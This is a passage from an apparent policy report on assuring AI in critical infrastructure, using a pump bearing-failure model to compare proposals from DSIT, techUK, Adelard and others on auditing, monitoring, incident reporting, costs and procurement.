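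The pump model would stay in the first stage only if the plant showed that it can't interfere with safety functions and that false alarms don't put undue stress on staff. Adelard rates risk partly by how easily people or monitors can detect a failure. A hard-to-detect failure is low risk if it has no effect on safety functions, but medium risk if it has even a minor effect. If the plant stopped inspecting bearings because it trusted the model, the same software could move from low to medium risk.

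In the United States, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue in *Load-Bearing* (2026) for acting before operators come to depend on AI. They draw a comparison with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They also expect AI to replace staff, leaving fewer opportunities for people to intervene or reverse course. At the plant, returning to inspections would get harder as the crew lost practice.

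| Proposal | How it would work | Who bears the cost | Main support for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | Train and certify assessors, and improve their access to information | Assessors and their clients, with £11 million of public money for new methods | Comparison with the cybersecurity profession |
| techUK | Use purchasing, monitoring and incident reports to hold people accountable | Operators and suppliers, who could save money by reusing evidence | Members' examples, interviews and discussions with experts |
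| Adelard | Allow low-risk uses first and learn from them | The nuclear industry and its regulator, over as long as ten years | Expert judgement, which Adelard wants to check with case studies |
| Pendleton and colleagues | Apply established ways of managing risky technology before AI becomes entrenched | Governments and businesses, sooner than they might choose | Experience with earlier digital technology |

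These proposals are mostly compatible. Adelard's is the most useful to a plant operator deciding what to buy this year, because it ties the amount of evidence to the consequences of failure. An operator could follow all of techUK's advice on responsibility and purchasing without learning how many bearing failures its model may miss.

### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor's conclusions depend on what the supplier allows them to examine. DSIT describes a range of access, from "white box", which includes the model's inner workings, down to documents alone. The table applies this range to the pump.

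| Access | What the auditor could check | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Whether the supplier wrote requirements, recorded changes and reported keeping test data out of training | The documents may be wrong |
| The ability to run the model | How many failures it misses on records that the supplier has never seen | A rare fault may escape the tests |
| Training and test data | Labels, duplicate records and makes of pump | The data may not resemble conditions at this plant |
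| The network and its code | Hidden components, mathematical properties, and whether the plant received the version that the supplier tested | Nobody can write "this bearing is failing" as a property to prove |

For the pump, running the model on fresh records is probably more useful than seeing the network. It measures missed failures directly, and the supplier doesn't have to reveal its design. A plant that wanted AI to control the pump's speed would have a stronger reason to demand the network, because a verifier needs it to prove anything about how it behaves.

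Suppliers may deny auditors access in order to protect trade secrets, and DSIT accepts that showing auditors too much can create security and privacy risks. One solution is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment where an auditor can test a model without taking a copy. The AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy tools. If a supplier has kept poor records, even full cooperation won't produce the missing evidence.

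A less demanding measure is to require the supplier to put its claims and evidence in one place. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* proposes an "AI system card" for this purpose. The card helps buyers notice gaps, such as a missing count of tested failures. But the supplier provides the information, so someone still has to check it.

### Monitoring and incident reports

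An audit assesses a model at one point in time. techUK wants operators to move from single assessments to continuous assurance, which in practice means deciding in advance which events will trigger a new assessment. For the pump, these could include a new version of the model, a replacement sensor, a different make of bearing, or less frequent inspections.

False alarms are easy to monitor because they are fairly common. Suppose the model normally averages one a month, at random times. A plant that reassesses the model after any month with four or more would do so needlessly about once every four years. If the rate rose to three a month, each month would have about a 35% chance of reaching four, so the plant would probably notice within a few months.

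Missed failures are much harder to monitor. If the plant has one bearing failure every five years and the model misses one in 100, the plant would expect one miss in 500 years. If the model actually missed one in ten, the plant would still wait 50 years on average to see a miss. But 50 similar plants sharing their records would see about ten bearing failures a year, and at that higher miss rate they would expect one miss a year. No single plant can check the supplier's main claim from its own experience, so incident reporting has to cover many operators.

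If the electrical trip stops the pump without an earlier warning from the model, even once, the plant also has good reason to reassess the model immediately. If the supplier's claim were true, the model would have only a 1% chance of missing the first failure that occurred.

techUK wants regulators to build AI into existing incident-reporting schemes instead of creating new ones. This would save operators from reporting the same event twice. However, a scheme that covers only disrupted services would miss the most useful reports. If the trip works and the standby pump starts, no customer loses power, and other plants may never hear that the model failed. Regulators would have to ask for near misses as well.

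Reports are also of little use if nobody can reconstruct what happened. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues warn that unlogged use of AI can leave an operator formally compliant but unable to prove it.

### Can buyers trust the auditors?

A certificate means little if auditors don't agree on what to measure. Suppose two auditors test the pump model on the same 300 failures. One counts any warning before the bearing seizes and finds 3 misses. The other counts only warnings at least 24 hours ahead, which is what the plant needs, and finds 12. They report "miss rates" of 1% and 4% for the same model.

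DSIT recognises this problem. It cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm, and warns that certifying assurance processes now could imply a consensus that doesn't exist. The National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards, has set up a Centre for AI Measurement to improve the underlying science. It would make sense to agree on tests for narrow uses first. Testing whether AI can detect bearing failures is a better starting point than testing for "trustworthiness", because engineers can open the pump afterwards and check the result.

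Existing accreditation doesn't provide evidence of how well an AI system performs. In September 2025, UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service, had seven certification bodies close to accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. That standard covers how an organisation manages AI, and its certificates don't state how often a system misses what it is meant to detect.

Another objection is that auditors have a reason to please whoever pays them. A supplier that dislikes one auditor's standards can hire another next year. Professional certification helps if an auditor can lose it for bad work, but a voluntary code of ethics is a weak deterrent. Accreditation includes a check on impartiality, yet the supplier would usually still choose the auditor. The plant could reduce the problem by choosing and paying the auditor itself, or a group of operators could share the cost.

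*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 interviews to examine several arrangements that defence and security organisations have tried. One intelligence organisation does most of its assurance in-house and uses outside tools only for specialist tasks. The police, who have less in-house expertise, had the National Physical Laboratory test live facial recognition for accuracy and bias, and the laboratory subcontracted a private company. Contractors would have less to gain from lenient testing if, as one interviewee wanted, the government set the criteria and pass marks, had contractors test against them, and then validated the system.

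Outside testing has drawbacks even with well-chosen auditors. Karner and colleagues found that police organisations tend to return to the same few vetted companies because they can't describe sensitive needs to the whole market. Nuclear operators could have the same difficulty. An operator also needs enough expertise of its own to know whether the auditor has tested the right thing.

It is harder to establish how often outside checks change what operators deploy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Outsiders can therefore find faults that developers have missed or left in place, but a count of faults doesn't show how many the developers fixed. The UK nuclear sandboxes can't settle the question either, because they dealt with mock safety cases. A better test of any audit scheme would record how often operators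 rejected, changed or restricted a system because of an audit.

### What small operators can afford

Checks on this scale could be too expensive for a small water company. DSIT points to the Common Criteria, a certification scheme for IT product security, where approval took six months to a year on average and many firms stayed out because of the cost.

techUK argues that suppliers and buyers can save money by reusing evidence. Suppose 40 operators buy the same pump model and each pays £30,000 for a full audit, for a total of £1.2 million. If they shared one £100,000 audit of the model and each spent £5,000 checking it against their own pumps and sensors, the total would be £300,000. The local check is the part a small operator will be tempted to skip, but the shared audit can't show whether the model suits its equipment.

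Contracts can also help test a supplier's claim. Suppose each missed failure costs the plant £200,000 in lost output when the trip stops the pump without warning. If the supplier is right that the model misses one failure in 100, paying for misses would cost it about £400 a year for this plant. If the model misses one in ten, it would pay about £4,000 a year. A supplier that believes its own figures should be willing to accept some liability. It may reasonably exclude faults it can't control, such as a badly calibrated sensor, but a refusal to cover any misses at all should make the plant doubt the claim.

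Insurers could ask similar questions on behalf of buyers who lack the expertise. techUK reports that insurers have begun to consider assurance practices when deciding what to cover.

### A checklist for buying the pump model

techUK held a workshop in March 2026 to find questions that separate real evidence from marketing. For the pump model, the plant could start with these.

| What to ask for | Why it matters |
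|---|---|
| The makes of pump, sensors and operating conditions in the training data | A good result on other pumps may not apply here |
| The number of failures tested, how the supplier chose them, and what counted as a miss | The claim of 99 in 100 needs about 300 representative failures without a miss |
| A trial on the plant's own records, run by someone the supplier doesn't pay | The supplier can't have tuned the model to them |
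| The right to bring in an auditor, who can run the model and inspect the data | Documents alone can't show that the model works |
| Notice of every change, with the right to refuse or undo it, and new AI features switched off by default | An update can make earlier tests irrelevant |
| Stored readings and scores, and copies of old versions | Investigators need them to reconstruct a missed failure |
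| Prompt notice of missed failures at other plants | One plant will see too few to judge the model |
| Payment for misses within the stated operating conditions | The supplier then has a reason to state its performance honestly |

A small operator may lack the bargaining power to get everything on this list. It should insist first on the test details and notice of changes, because it can do little checking of its own without them. If an independent electrical trip is in place, it might reasonably accept weaker answers on some of the other items, but not for AI that controls the pump.

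### Sector regulators or a general AI law?

techUK thinks existing sector regulators should lead. It supports the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill but doesn't consider it the right vehicle for governing AI. Sector regulators already know the hazards. ONR can judge what a missed bearing failure means for a reactor much better than a general AI regulator could, and it can ask for less evidence when a reliable trip protects the pump.

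The main weakness of this approach is that a sector regulator mostly supervises the operator, while the supplier holds the evidence. The same supplier may sell to power stations, water companies and railways, whose regulators could each ask for different tests. techUK proposes that regulators publish shared expectations. That would reduce duplication, but a supplier could still refuse to provide its test data and sell to a less demanding customer.

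A general law could address this narrower problem by requiring suppliers of AI for critical infrastructure to disclose their test results and give notice of changes. The EU AI Act imposes some duties of this kind for high-risk systems, but the pump model probably isn't one. Sector regulators could still limit how many failures a model may miss, and a small water company could check the test results against that limit without needing a large company's bargaining power to get them.
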